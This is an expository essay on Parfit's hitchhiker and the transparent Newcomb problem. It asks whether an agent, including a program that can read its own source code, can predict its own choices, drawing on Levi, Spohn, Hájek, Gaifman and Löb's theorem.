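# Parfit's Hitchhiker and Self-Knowledge: Can an Agent Treat Its Own Source Code as Evidence About What It Will Decide?

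## What is Parfit's hitchhiker case, and what could source code be evidence of?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A traveller stranded in a desert will get a lift only if the driver expects to be paid at the end of the journey, when the traveller no longer gains anything by paying. Philosophers use the case to ask whether a rational agent would pay. The case raises a further question if the agent is a program with access to its own source code, the full description of how it turns observations into actions. Such an agent seems able to look up whether it will pay, even though it still has to decide.

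### Parfit's story

The British philosopher Derek Parfit told the story in the first person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and his traveller is a motorist, not a hitchhiker. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a rescue. He cannot hand over the reward yet, so he promises to do so when they reach his home. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him. So he knows he will break his promise. The stranger can tell, and drives on without him.

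Each assumption rules out a way for the man to escape the problem. If he could pay in advance, he would need no promise, and if other cars were passing, losing one lift would matter little. If he could lie well, he would get the lift and keep the money. Parfit calls someone who cannot lie well "transparent", and transparency in general is the degree to which others can tell what an agent will do or intends to do. Parfit also stipulates that paying would be worse for the man, which rules out a reward so small, or a reputation so valuable, that keeping the promise would benefit him. The man's self-knowledge also matters, because if he had sincerely but wrongly expected to pay, he would have shown no sign of lying.

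Parfit calls the man "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit prefers this term to "self-interested" because such a person need not be selfish or always have his own good in view, and may often act out of love for a friend, for example. The disposition (a standing tendency to act in a certain way) that would have saved him is being "trustworthy", which for Parfit means keeping promises even when doing so is worse for oneself.

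Parfit's target was the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible. A thief who keeps getting caught does badly by pursuing his own interest because he is incompetent, but the man in the desert loses his rescue solely because of his disposition, which the theory ranks as the most rational. One could object that he could simply decide in the desert to keep his promise, but Parfit replied that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

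### The version with numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put figures on the case. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, death in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. With a free rescue as the zero point, the payoffs are these:

| What happens | Payoff to the agent |
|---|---|
| The driver rescues the agent, who then refuses to pay | $0 |
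| The driver rescues the agent, who then pays | −$1,000 |
| The driver leaves the agent behind | −$1,000,000 |

The dollars measure everything the agent cares about, so no gratitude or guilt remains to tip the balance.

Versions differ over what the driver detects. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, the driver is Paul Ekman, an expert on facial expressions, who asks whether the agent can honestly say that it will pay. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the driver predicts the payment itself. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a lie detector and a few paragraphs later describe a driver who helps only if she predicts payment. Lie detection and prediction give the same result as long as the agent is right about what it will do. But if an agent sincerely expects to pay and will in fact refuse, it passes a lie detector, while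 a good predictor would foresee the refusal. From here on, the driver predicts whether the agent will pay, so we can ask what she can learn from the code without first settling what the agent knows about itself.

Suppose the driver is 99% accurate, meaning that she rescues 99 of every 100 agents who would pay and abandons 99 of every 100 who would refuse. An agent who would pay then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000), or −$10,990. An agent who would refuse has an expected payoff of 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0, or −$990,000. With these payoffs, agents who would pay do better on average whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%, which supports Arbital's remark that a fairly good reader of faces is enough to raise the problem.

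These sums compare kinds of agent before anyone knows whether the driver will stop. An agent already in the city chooses between $0 and −$1,000. Because the driver sometimes errs, a few agents of the kind that refuses to pay also reach the city.

### Programs, policies and the two standard theories

The simplest agents that could face this case have two lines of code each. Call the first one PAYER:

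```
if observation == "in the city":
    return "pay"
```

REFUSER is the same program with a different last word:

```
if observation == "in the city":
    return "refuse"
```

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent has a choice only in the city, because in the desert it can only wait for the driver's decision, so its policy is either "pay" or "refuse". Each program determines one policy, but many programs can share the same one. A program that weighed honour against money for an hour before returning "pay" would have the same policy as PAYER, and a driver who cares only about her $1,000 has no reason to treat the two differently.

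Both programs are also deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same act. The driver's 1% of errors therefore come from misreading the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the limiting case, in which a perfect model of a deterministic agent always produces the same act as the agent. Randomness needs only a small adjustment. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) let the agent observe a random event, such as a coin toss, before it acts, and the policy assigns an act to each result. They are interested in agents that face exact copies or near-perfect predictors of themselves, partly because this seldom happens to people, whereas others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code.

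Anyone who reads PAYER can easily see what it will do. But if the second line were "return whichever act has the higher expected utility", a reader with the full code would still have to do the calculation to learn the answer. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. MacDermott and colleagues give an example with this difficulty, a game between two agents with identical code, where a player can find out what their shared policy does only by making its own decision.

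The new line is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the agent should work out what to expect from an act. The two best-known answers differ in what they allow the agent to infer from the act. Here A stands for the act, O for what the agent has observed and U for utility.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had performed, given everything one knows. That is the act *a* with the highest value of

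E(U | A = a, O = o)

In this formula, the agent treats its own act as evidence and updates all its beliefs on it, including beliefs about the past.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, the act with the highest value of

E(U | do(A = a), O = o)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It represents an outside intervention that sets the act. The act's effects change with it, but everything else stays the same, including whatever would normally have produced the act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the same idea as the expected utility the agent would have if an intervention fixed its act. He also complains that the usual notation doesn't make clear whose probabilities these are. In both formulas here they are the agent's own,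 so the agent's beliefs about its own code can affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which bring one about.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that one; otherwise she left it empty. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the million is inside. The expected value is $990,000, against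 $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem that leads to the hitchhiker case. A friend has seen inside the second, opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. Whatever she saw, she would signal "both". If the second box is made transparent too, the agent can see what the friend saw. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

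Seeing a full box corresponds to finding oneself in the city, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to paying the driver. The payoffs match as well:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, refuses | $0 | Box full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | Box full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Left behind | −$1,000,000 | Box empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

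Each figure on the right is the one on the left plus $1,001,000, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues calculate average winnings of $990,010 for agents bound in advance to take one box when the million is there, and $11,000 for agents who take both. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each gives the hitchhiker's figures of −$10,990 and −$990,000.

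Yudkowsky and Soares call Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem precisely equivalent. The equivalence assumes that an agent who sees an empty box takes the visible $1,000, because that agent still has a choice to make, whereas an agent abandoned in the desert does not.

The wording of the prediction matters too. Suppose the predictor had to forecast whether the agent will take one box, and the agent's policy was to take one box only when the million is missing. The forecast would always be wrong, because the agent would take both boxes if the predictor put the million in and one if it didn't. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast the agent's response to one particular observation, a full box. The hitchhiker's driver does this without any special stipulation, because she only wants to know what the agent would do in the city.

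People do not intuitively treat the two cases as equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both boxes, and they suspect that the vividness of dying in a desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, explains the difference. The box case involves no promise or debt of gratitude, so it is a useful check on any argument for paying that claims to rest on self-interest alone. Arbital points out a different advantage of the desert case, which is that the driver has an ordinary motive for caring what the agent will do.

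### Evidence for whom, and of what?

The following argument mixes three questions: the code returns "pay", so the agent will pay, so the driver rescues it, so the agent ought to pay.

The driver can use the agent's code as evidence to predict someone else's act. If the agent is deterministic and she can work out what its program returns on the input "in the city", she can predict whether it will pay, much as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do at fifteen degrees. She may misread a long program or test it on the wrong input, but any forecast carries such risks. She learns what the agent would do if it reached the city, even if she then leaves it in the desert.

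The agent in the desert could also predict itself by analyzing the code as the driver does. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Academian and Heighn describe the agent running a model of its later decision procedure to find out whether it can truthfully answer "yes". Its position still differs from the driver's. The program is now analyzing itself, and if its later choice depends on what it concludes in the desert, the calculation has to include its own result. The agent is also predicting a choice that it regards as its own to make. Parfit's reply to the man who wants to decide to keep his promise depends on this conflict between knowing and deciding.

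Suppose the agent has been rescued and is now in the city, where it reads its program and finds PAYER. It then has excellent evidence that it will pay, but evidence that one will do something is not in general a reason to do it. A man who learns that he will oversleep tomorrow has not gained a reason to oversleep. If the code does give the agent a reason to pay, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by supporting a conclusion about what would have happened had the program returned "refuse". Arbital's analysis depends on such a link, in which the program's output in the city settles both whether the agent pays and what it could honestly have told the driver beforehand. It is disputed whether an agent already safe in the city may reason from that link.

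A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. The driver can read PAYER without error, although PAYER has no beliefs and predicts nothing. A woman who has always paid her debts may foresee in the desert that she will pay, yet be unable to say at the cash machine how paying will benefit her. And a traveller who knows nothing about how his own mind works might still have a reason to pay, if the rescue depended in the right way on what he would do.

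## Can an agent predict a choice that it has still to make?

Deciding in the desert to hand over the reward would get Parfit's stranded man home, so even he seems to have a good reason to make that decision. Parfit's reply to this objection has five steps:

1. The man knows that, once he is home, handing over the reward will be worse for him.
2. He knows that he is never self-denying, so he never does what he believes will be worse for him.
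3. He therefore knows that he will not hand over the reward.
4. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.
5. So the man cannot decide, in the desert, to hand over the reward.

The first two steps are part of the story, and the third follows as long as the man's character stays the same until he gets home. The argument depends mainly on step 4, a claim about everyone that turns a fact about what the man knows into a limit on what he can decide. Without it, he could know exactly what he was like and still decide to act differently this once.

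Parfit added that if the man can decide to keep his promise, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying. Parfit also assumed that the man would believe this only if it were true. This assumption excludes someone who convinces himself that he will pay when he won't.

According to step 4, a person cannot both know that they will not do something and decide to do it. This leaves open whether the knowledge or the decision is ruled out. In Parfit's story, the man has the knowledge and so cannot make the decision. Several philosophers have argued instead that a person who really is deciding cannot predict what they will choose.

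### The thesis and Spohn's first argument for it

The American philosopher Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak version from a strong one. On the weak thesis, an agent that is making a choice gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all. The strong thesis therefore rules out option credences, which are the probabilities an agent assigns to acts while deciding whether to perform them.

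Parfit's argument needs only something like the weak thesis. A man who gave himself one chance in ten of paying would not know that he was going to refuse, so step 4 would leave him free to decide. The strong thesis goes much further, because it implies that an agent at the cash machine cannot be 70% confident that it will pay while it is still deciding, although the driver beside it can be.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn gave the simplest argument for this view. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) observed that a decision depends on what the agent expects each act to lead to and how much it likes those results. The agent at the cash machine compares −$1,000 for paying with $0 for refusing. The probability that it will pay is not part of this comparison, so the result is the same whether that probability is 5% or 95%. Since choices and preferences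 would never reveal such a number, Spohn concluded that a model of decision-making should not contain one.

People do talk about how likely they are to do things. On Spohn's reading, someone who says in summer that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best. It probably won't be warm enough, and nobody is likely to offer him a thousand marks to do it. The remark is out of place once he is choosing what to wear in January.

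### A bet on "I will pay"

Spohn's second argument concerns betting, which many theorists use to measure how strongly people believe things. Suppose a ticket pays a prize if some statement turns out to be true. A person's betting rate is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by the prize. Someone whose price is $45 for a ticket that may pay $100 has a betting rate of 0.45 and, on this approach, a credence of 45%.

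Now offer the agent at the cash machine a ticket on the statement "I will pay the driver". Here are two such tickets, each priced at two-thirds of its prize:

| What the agent does | Ticket costs $3,000, prize $4,500 | Ticket costs $1,200, prize $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket and pays the driver | +$500 | −$400 |
| Buys the ticket and refuses | −$3,000 | −$1,200 |
| Declines the ticket and pays the driver | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
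| Declines the ticket and refuses | $0 | $0 |

The agent does best to buy the first ticket and pay the driver, but to decline the second and refuse to pay. If these were bets on rain, someone who gave rain a 50% chance would turn down both, because the odds are the same. Here the agent's choice depends on whether the net gain, the prize minus the price, exceeds the $1,000 that the driver wants, and not on the odds. The agent would even give $99,000 for a ticket with a prize of $100,500, at odds of more than 98%, because its net gain is also $1,500. A bet on one's own act is in effect a bonus for performing it, so it can't measure how likely one thought the act was beforehand.

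Rabinowicz found a flaw in this version of the argument. An agent should buy the first ticket only if it is confident that it will then pay. If it is certain that it will pay because it is certain of its own rationality, it already has the kind of certainty about its own choice that even the weak thesis rules out. He repaired the argument by assuming only that being offered the ticket makes the agent more likely to pay. A betting rate then can't measure the probability of paying, because the offer changes that probability.

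The repaired argument proves too much, however, because it implies that nobody could ever assign a probability to their own future acts. Suppose someone sells the agent the first ticket in the desert. The agent now has a reason to pay when it reaches the city, so the offer has again changed the probability. Rabinowicz considered a way out, in which the agent forgets about the ticket as soon as it has bought it, so that the ticket can't influence the later choice. But if the agent is making the choice at the same moment as the bet, it has no time to forget.

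Levi's own argument, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), uses a bet on the act that the agent prefers. Suppose the agent in the city prefers refusing to pay and can buy a ticket that pays $1,000 if it refuses. It controls whether it refuses, so it loses nothing by buying the ticket at any price up to $1,000 and then refusing. Its betting rate for refusing is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will refuse, and by the weak thesis paying is no longer one of its options. The same reasoning would always remove every option except the best. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, because no agent would ever have an irrational option.

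Rabinowicz objected that an agent willing to buy the ticket and refuse, as a package, need not be willing to buy the ticket by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi answered that an agent who is choosing controls the whole package, and that a bet "on its own" makes sense only for someone who isn't choosing. Levi seems right about what the agent in the city would be willing to buy. But this settles what the agent believes only if betting rates and beliefs are the same thing.

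Levi agreed that his argument depends on that condition, and he complained that Rabinowicz had reported him as making the stronger claim that an agent with betting rates for its own options is incoherent. Levi held that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its options while deliberating, but that these are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He thought the agent should not use the same numbers both as its credences about its options and as its betting rates. Levi acknowledged that he had not spelled out this condition in his earlier papers. He also allowed that someone could, without contradicting himself, accept a theory of choice that never rules anything out. The corrected thesis is a recommendation about which probabilities are worth having, and it no longer implies that an agent who predicts its own choice has made a logical mistake.

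### Three defences of option credences

Rabinowicz accepted that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options and concluded that betting rates are sometimes a poor measure of belief. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop sharply. It would be strange to infer that, before anyone mentioned a bet, he had no confidence that he would fall asleep.

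Rabinowicz's best point against the claim that option credences are useless is that an agent can have good evidence for them before it deliberates. It may have estimated yesterday, on good grounds, how likely it was to choose a certain option today. When it starts deliberating, it still has those grounds and has learned nothing that undermines them, so it has no reason to drop the estimate unless keeping it does some harm. The estimate may even be useful, since an agent with limited time can use it to spend less time on unattractive options that it will almost certainly not choose.

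Hájek develops the point about evidence with a case of mistaken identity. You know a great deal about an agent's situation and habits, and have formed credences about what it will choose. Then you discover that the agent is you. The strong thesis implies that if you are deliberating about that choice, you can no longer have those credences, although you still have all your evidence about the agent. The same problem arises with source code. Suppose an agent at the cash machine is reading a long program, has tested it on similar inputs, and is 90% confident that it returns "pay". It then notices from the file name that the program is its own. If it is deliberating about whether to pay, the strong thesis requires it to give up its 90% credence, although the code is the same and the driver, who has the same file and test results, may keep hers.

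Hájek also questions Levi's step from being certain that one will choose rationally to being certain what one will choose. An agent can be sure that it will take the best option and still have to deliberate, because it does not immediately see which option that is. A program that ends with "return whichever act has the higher expected utility" is in this position until it finishes the calculation.

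The decision theorist James Joyce went furthest, holding that deliberation requires prediction. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he treats beliefs about one's own decision as part of how one decides. An agent can regard paying as under its control only if it believes that deciding to pay would make it pay. While it deliberates, its confidence in "I decide to pay" rises or falls with how good paying looks, and when that confidence reaches certainty, it has decided. Because these beliefs are self-fulfilling, becoming more confident gives the agent evidence that its confidence is justified, whereas in any other matter this would be wishful thinking.

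Joyce still thought that reasoning of the form "I am likely to pay, so I should pay" is always fallacious. He also thought that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence it already has about what it is likely to do. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis.

### Credence, deliberation and agent

That last concession led Liu and Price to conclude that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Both think that an agent does not choose by consulting evidence about its own habits. Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief, so he thinks the agent has beliefs about its act throughout deliberation. Levi denies that these are predictions, because he reserves that word for beliefs that rest on ordinary evidence. Liu and Price trace Levi's usage to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who defined credences by the choices they lead to. In Ramsey's system, an agent cannot have a credence about the very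 choice that is supposed to reveal its credences.

The word "agent" causes similar trouble. Suppose a man's phone uses his past purchases to estimate how likely he is to choose each of his options. If the phone counts as part of the agent, the agent has option credences and the strong thesis is trivially false. A second paper, *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), applies the same treatment to Hájek, who calls the strong thesis DARC ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"). Suppose a detective was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it through. We can say either that she still has her old credence or that she is between credences, but nobody should act on the 75% until she has finished thinking.

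They do think a substantial issue remains after the terms are clarified. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, they distinguish two ways of answering "What am I going to do?" A person can look at the evidence about themselves, as an observer would, or consider what there is most reason to do and decide. Someone who takes responsibility for the choice answers in the second way, and sets the first aside while doing so.

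The diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well. It fits Hájek less well, since he thinks the estimate based on evidence survives deliberation. Price had earlier suggested that an agent's option credences might be "muted", existing without influencing the choice, and Hájek replied that muted credences are still credences. The remaining disagreement looks small when the agent is a program. The program might store the value 0.9 in a variable that the routine choosing between paying and refusing doesn't read, but that another routine reads to plan the next day's spending. Everyone could agree on that description and still disagree about whether to call the variable a credence.

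Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a position between the two sides. In a case she borrows from Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. A second runner always keeps her resolutions but can get a place only through a lottery, in which she has a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each of them running the marathon. But the first runner would be wrong to view her 30% as the second does, because whether she gives up training is up to her, whereas nobody can decide to win a lottery.

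Vavova thinks the first runner should still take the figure into account. A long-time smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try at a stressful time with nobody to help, and fail for that reason. So the record is relevant to how one goes about something difficult, even if it doesn't have the same significance as the odds in a lottery. It is unclear how to put this into numbers. Vavova sketches two possibilities: the runner might be more confident of success than her record warrants, or she might treat the record as weaker evidence than lottery odds. The first would not help much in the desert, because the driver is in the bookmaker's position. If she goes by the traveller's record, his extra confidence won't get him a lift.

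### The payment as a later act

Most of this debate is about acts that an agent is choosing between now, but in the desert, the hitchhiker's payment is still hours away. Liu and Price separate the two situations with an example. The owner of a guesthouse asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says "yes" to the first question, he has ordered toast and must pay for it even if he leaves it. His answer to the second is only a forecast, so if he says "yes" every day and never orders any, he has forecast badly but owes nothing.

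When the driver asks "Will you pay me in the city?", she is asking about a choice that the agent has still to make. In the desert, the agent can only answer her and wait. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi said that an agent at the first stage of a series of choices doesn't yet regard the second-stage options as available. It can predict its own later choices as it predicts other people's. Joyce limited his evidential autonomy thesis to acts about which the agent is currently deliberating, and Spohn's remark about shorts is acceptable in summer, before he has to choose. Vavova is more guarded. She thinks that someone who treats a future act purely as a matter for prediction ignores her own agency, but that this may be harmless if she only wants a prediction.

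Not everyone draws the line there. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn later seemed to consider extending the strong thesis to future acts, and that the philosopher Frederic Schick applied the weak thesis to options an agent expects to face. The hitchhiker case shows what the stronger extension would cost. Given the driver's 99% accuracy, the agent's credences have to satisfy

P(rescue) = 0.99 × P(would pay) + 0.01 × (1 − P(would pay))

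An agent that thinks it has an 80% chance of rescue must also assign a probability of about 81% to the claim that it would pay. Spohn himself pointed out that without probabilities for acts, there can be none for events that depend on them. So if the agent in the desert could have no credence about paying, it could have none about being rescued either, and could not sensibly decide whether to ration its water.

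In the city, the agent's options are to pay or refuse, so the thesis applies in full. The strong version requires the agent to set aside its desert forecast while it deliberates. On the weak version, it may keep the forecast if it is less than certain. An agent that has read the two lines of PAYER is certain that it will pay, so by Levi's standard refusing is not an option and it has nothing left to decide. Hájek objects that a diner who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white. Programs that can prove what they will output face an exact form of this difficulty. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the related possibility that even full information about a free agent that does not choose at random will not always be enough to predict it.

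The agent in the city loses little by having no forecast of its own choice, because it can compare −$1,000 with $0 without one. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by what the act would be evidence for, but as Rabinowicz notes, it can work with probabilities of outcomes given acts, without any probability for the acts themselves. Levi thinks this is difficult in Newcomb's problem, because the usual description gives the probability of the choice given the prediction. Deriving the probability of the prediction given the choice requires a probability for each prediction, and from that one could calculate a probability for each choice. The driver's accuracy avoids this problem, because it is already the chance of rescue given what the agent would do.

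### If the agent can settle the matter in the desert

The difference between a later act and a present option also affects how much Parfit needs step 4. If nothing the man does in the desert can affect whether he pays, then he can't decide there whether to pay, and step 4 isn't needed. The same would be true of a trustworthy man, who could only foresee that he will pay. If the man can instead settle the matter now, by a resolution strong enough to last until he is home, then the argument stops at step 3. He doesn't yet know that he will refuse, because he doesn't know that he will still be never self-denying when he gets home. Parfit could accept this, since he held only that it would be worse for the man to be, and remain, never self-denying. He also thought that people can change their own motives, for instance by developing habits or changing their work, though these methods are slow and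 the man is stranded at midnight.

For a program, the two possibilities are easy to tell apart. If the code that will run in the city is fixed, an agent in the desert can only read it and forecast the result. If the agent can rewrite the last line, it can choose to do so now. The second case is like a guesthouse that lets guests order toast a day ahead. Liu and Price say the owner would have to allow this before she could charge for it.

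Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis also covers a later act if that act depends on something the agent can do now. On this thesis, an agent deciding whether to resolve to pay can have no overall probability of paying. It can still have a probability of paying *given* that it resolves to, and it badly needs that forecast. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues more generally that the case against self-prediction does not support a complete ban on using it in deliberation.

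Take an agent with the marathon runner's record, which keeps 30% of its resolutions and would certainly refuse if it made none. Assume that the driver is as good as before at telling whether the agent would in fact pay. Without a resolution the agent expects −$990,000. With one, it has a 30% chance of being an agent that would pay, which is worth −$10,990 on average, and a 70% chance of being one that would refuse:

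0.3 × (−$10,990) + 0.7 × (−$990,000) = −$696,297

So even a resolution that will probably fail is well worth making, if the agent can make it sincerely while expecting to have no reason to carry it out. Each percentage point of reliability adds about $9,790, and an agent that could rewrite its last line and be sure of the result would gain $979,010. The calculation uses a forecast of what the agent will do in the city, but doesn't assign a probability to its making the resolution.

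## What goes wrong when an agent is certain of its choice before choosing?

Levi thought that an agent certain of its choice has nothing left to decide. An agent that reasons about its own code can face a worse problem, because its reasoning about what it will do can help cause the act. It may then pay the driver because of a valid proof that doesn't depend on the driver at all. To see how, we first need to know how a program can refer to itself.

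### A program that contains its own description

A program can't simply quote its whole text, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program while being only a part of it. The American logician Stephen Kleene found a way round this in 1938. His recursion theorem implies that, for any computation that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that computation on its own text. The trick, which programmers call quining, also works in English:

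> Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks: "Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. A hitchhiker program can rebuild its own code in the same way and then analyze it instead of printing it.

Having the text is not the same as knowing what it returns. The obvious way to find out is to run it:

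```
if observation == "in the city":
    forecast = run(my_code, "in the city")
    return whichever act looks better given forecast
```

The copy gets the same observation, so it starts by running another copy, which runs another, and none of them ever returns an act. If the agent runs this code in the desert to forecast whether it will pay, it also waits forever. PAYER's line for the city doesn't require a forecast, so an agent with that line could run it in the desert and get an answer at once.

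*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a related problem of size. An agent that modelled its surroundings in every detail would also have to model itself, and this self-model would be as big as the agent. An agent can avoid both problems by reasoning about its code without running it, much as a reader can see that a program returns "pay" without working through the hour of calculation before it.

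### Predictions that the agent gets to see

Reasoning about code has a limit of its own. Suppose the driver must announce her prediction at the cash machine, and the agent runs this program:

```
if announcement == "you will pay":
    return "refuse"
else:
    return "pay"
```

The driver can read the agent's program and knows how it will respond to anything she says. But the agent does the opposite of whatever she announces, so even a more powerful predictor could not announce a correct prediction. She can still predict correctly if she writes "pay" on a slip of paper and keeps it in her pocket, because the agent pays when it hears no announcement.

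The philosopher Amanda Askell bases an argument on such a case in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* A machine predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. A rebel called Bob avoids any act that someone predicts he is at least 50% likely to perform, and performs any act that someone predicts is less likely than that. Researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do once he has seen its prediction. It can't all be true that the machine is accurate about every process, that Bob defies every prediction he sees, and that the researchers can show Bob the machine's prediction.

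Askell compares this with the halting problem, the question of whether a program could tell, for any program and input, if that program will ever stop. We conclude that no such perfect predictor exists. But in the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, people usually conclude that he can't succeed. Askell finds it implausible that Bob couldn't defy someone else's prediction, so she leans towards accepting a limit on prediction. She is more willing to say that Bob couldn't defy his own. After forming an intention, he might be unable to avoid predicting his action accurately before he acts, and then he would never get the chance to rebel.

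Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can also go wrong by doing whatever it is told it will do. Either announcement, that it will pay or that it will refuse, would then come true, so the driver can choose the one that earns her $1,000.

In the ordinary hitchhiker case, the driver stops only for agents she expects to pay, so a rescued agent can infer her prediction. But an agent that defies this prediction is just one that refuses to pay whenever it reaches the city. The driver can correctly predict that refusal and drive on, so the agent never reaches the city to prove her wrong.

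### Gaifman's ban on cycles

The philosopher Haim Gaifman thinks an agent should not use forecasts of its own choice in its reasoning, even accurate ones. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), he tells the story of Eve, whose friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns Eve not to lend the money and adds that Eve will lend it anyway.

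Eve weighs experts' opinions by their track records. Lending has an expected value of 8.9 units by her own estimates and −3.3 by Cassandra's. If Cassandra's opinion has weight 0.8, the combined figure is −0.86, so Eve should keep her money. But keeping it would falsify Cassandra's second prediction, that Eve will lend. If that failure cuts the weight of Cassandra's opinion to 0.7, the combined figure is +0.36, and Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight again, so Eve should not lend.

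Gaifman breaks the loop with a principle of acyclicity. An agent's reasons for choosing may refer to the available options, but they may not refer in any essential way to its own choosing among them. Eve must therefore leave the second prediction out of her deliberation, and she doesn't lend. The principle has an exception for signalling. For example, someone may meet a friend at the airport, even though she needs no help, so that she will know he chose to come.

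On this view, an agent in the city is not allowed to reason "my code returns 'pay', so I should pay". The exception might help in the desert, where the agent wants the driver to know what it has chosen, but paying in the city can't change what the driver believed hours earlier. Gaifman does let you rely on a forecast in one case. If a friend who knows your estimates and preferences does the sums faster and tells you what you will choose, you may take her word and stop calculating, because you have already decided to take whichever option comes out best and she is only doing the arithmetic for you. An agent could use a stored result of its own code in the same way.

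Gaifman's principle is hard to apply to a program that decides by searching for proofs. This is because such a program evaluates paying by considering the statement "this program returns 'pay'", which describes both the option and the act of choosing it.

### Löb's theorem

The German logician Martin Löb proved the theorem behind this trouble in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. By this theorem, if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

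This is surprising because we expect a trustworthy system to prove only true things, and so to be able to prove that conditional for every P. Löb showed that it can prove the conditional only when it can already prove P. If P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, so a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof depends on quining:

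1. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "if G has a proof, then P".
2. Suppose G has a proof. The system can then prove "if G has a proof, then P". It can also check the proof of G, and so prove that G has one. It can therefore prove P.
3. By assumption, the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P". So if G has a proof, P is true.
4. That last conditional is G itself, and the system can carry out all of this reasoning, so G has a proof.
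5. By step 3, P follows.

Standard logics of knowledge and belief are vulnerable too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that they become inconsistent once agents can form such self-referring sentences, and proposes weaker logics that avoid this. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies even to agents with limited memory and speed. This version also explains how programs that read each other's code can use proofs to reach cooperation.

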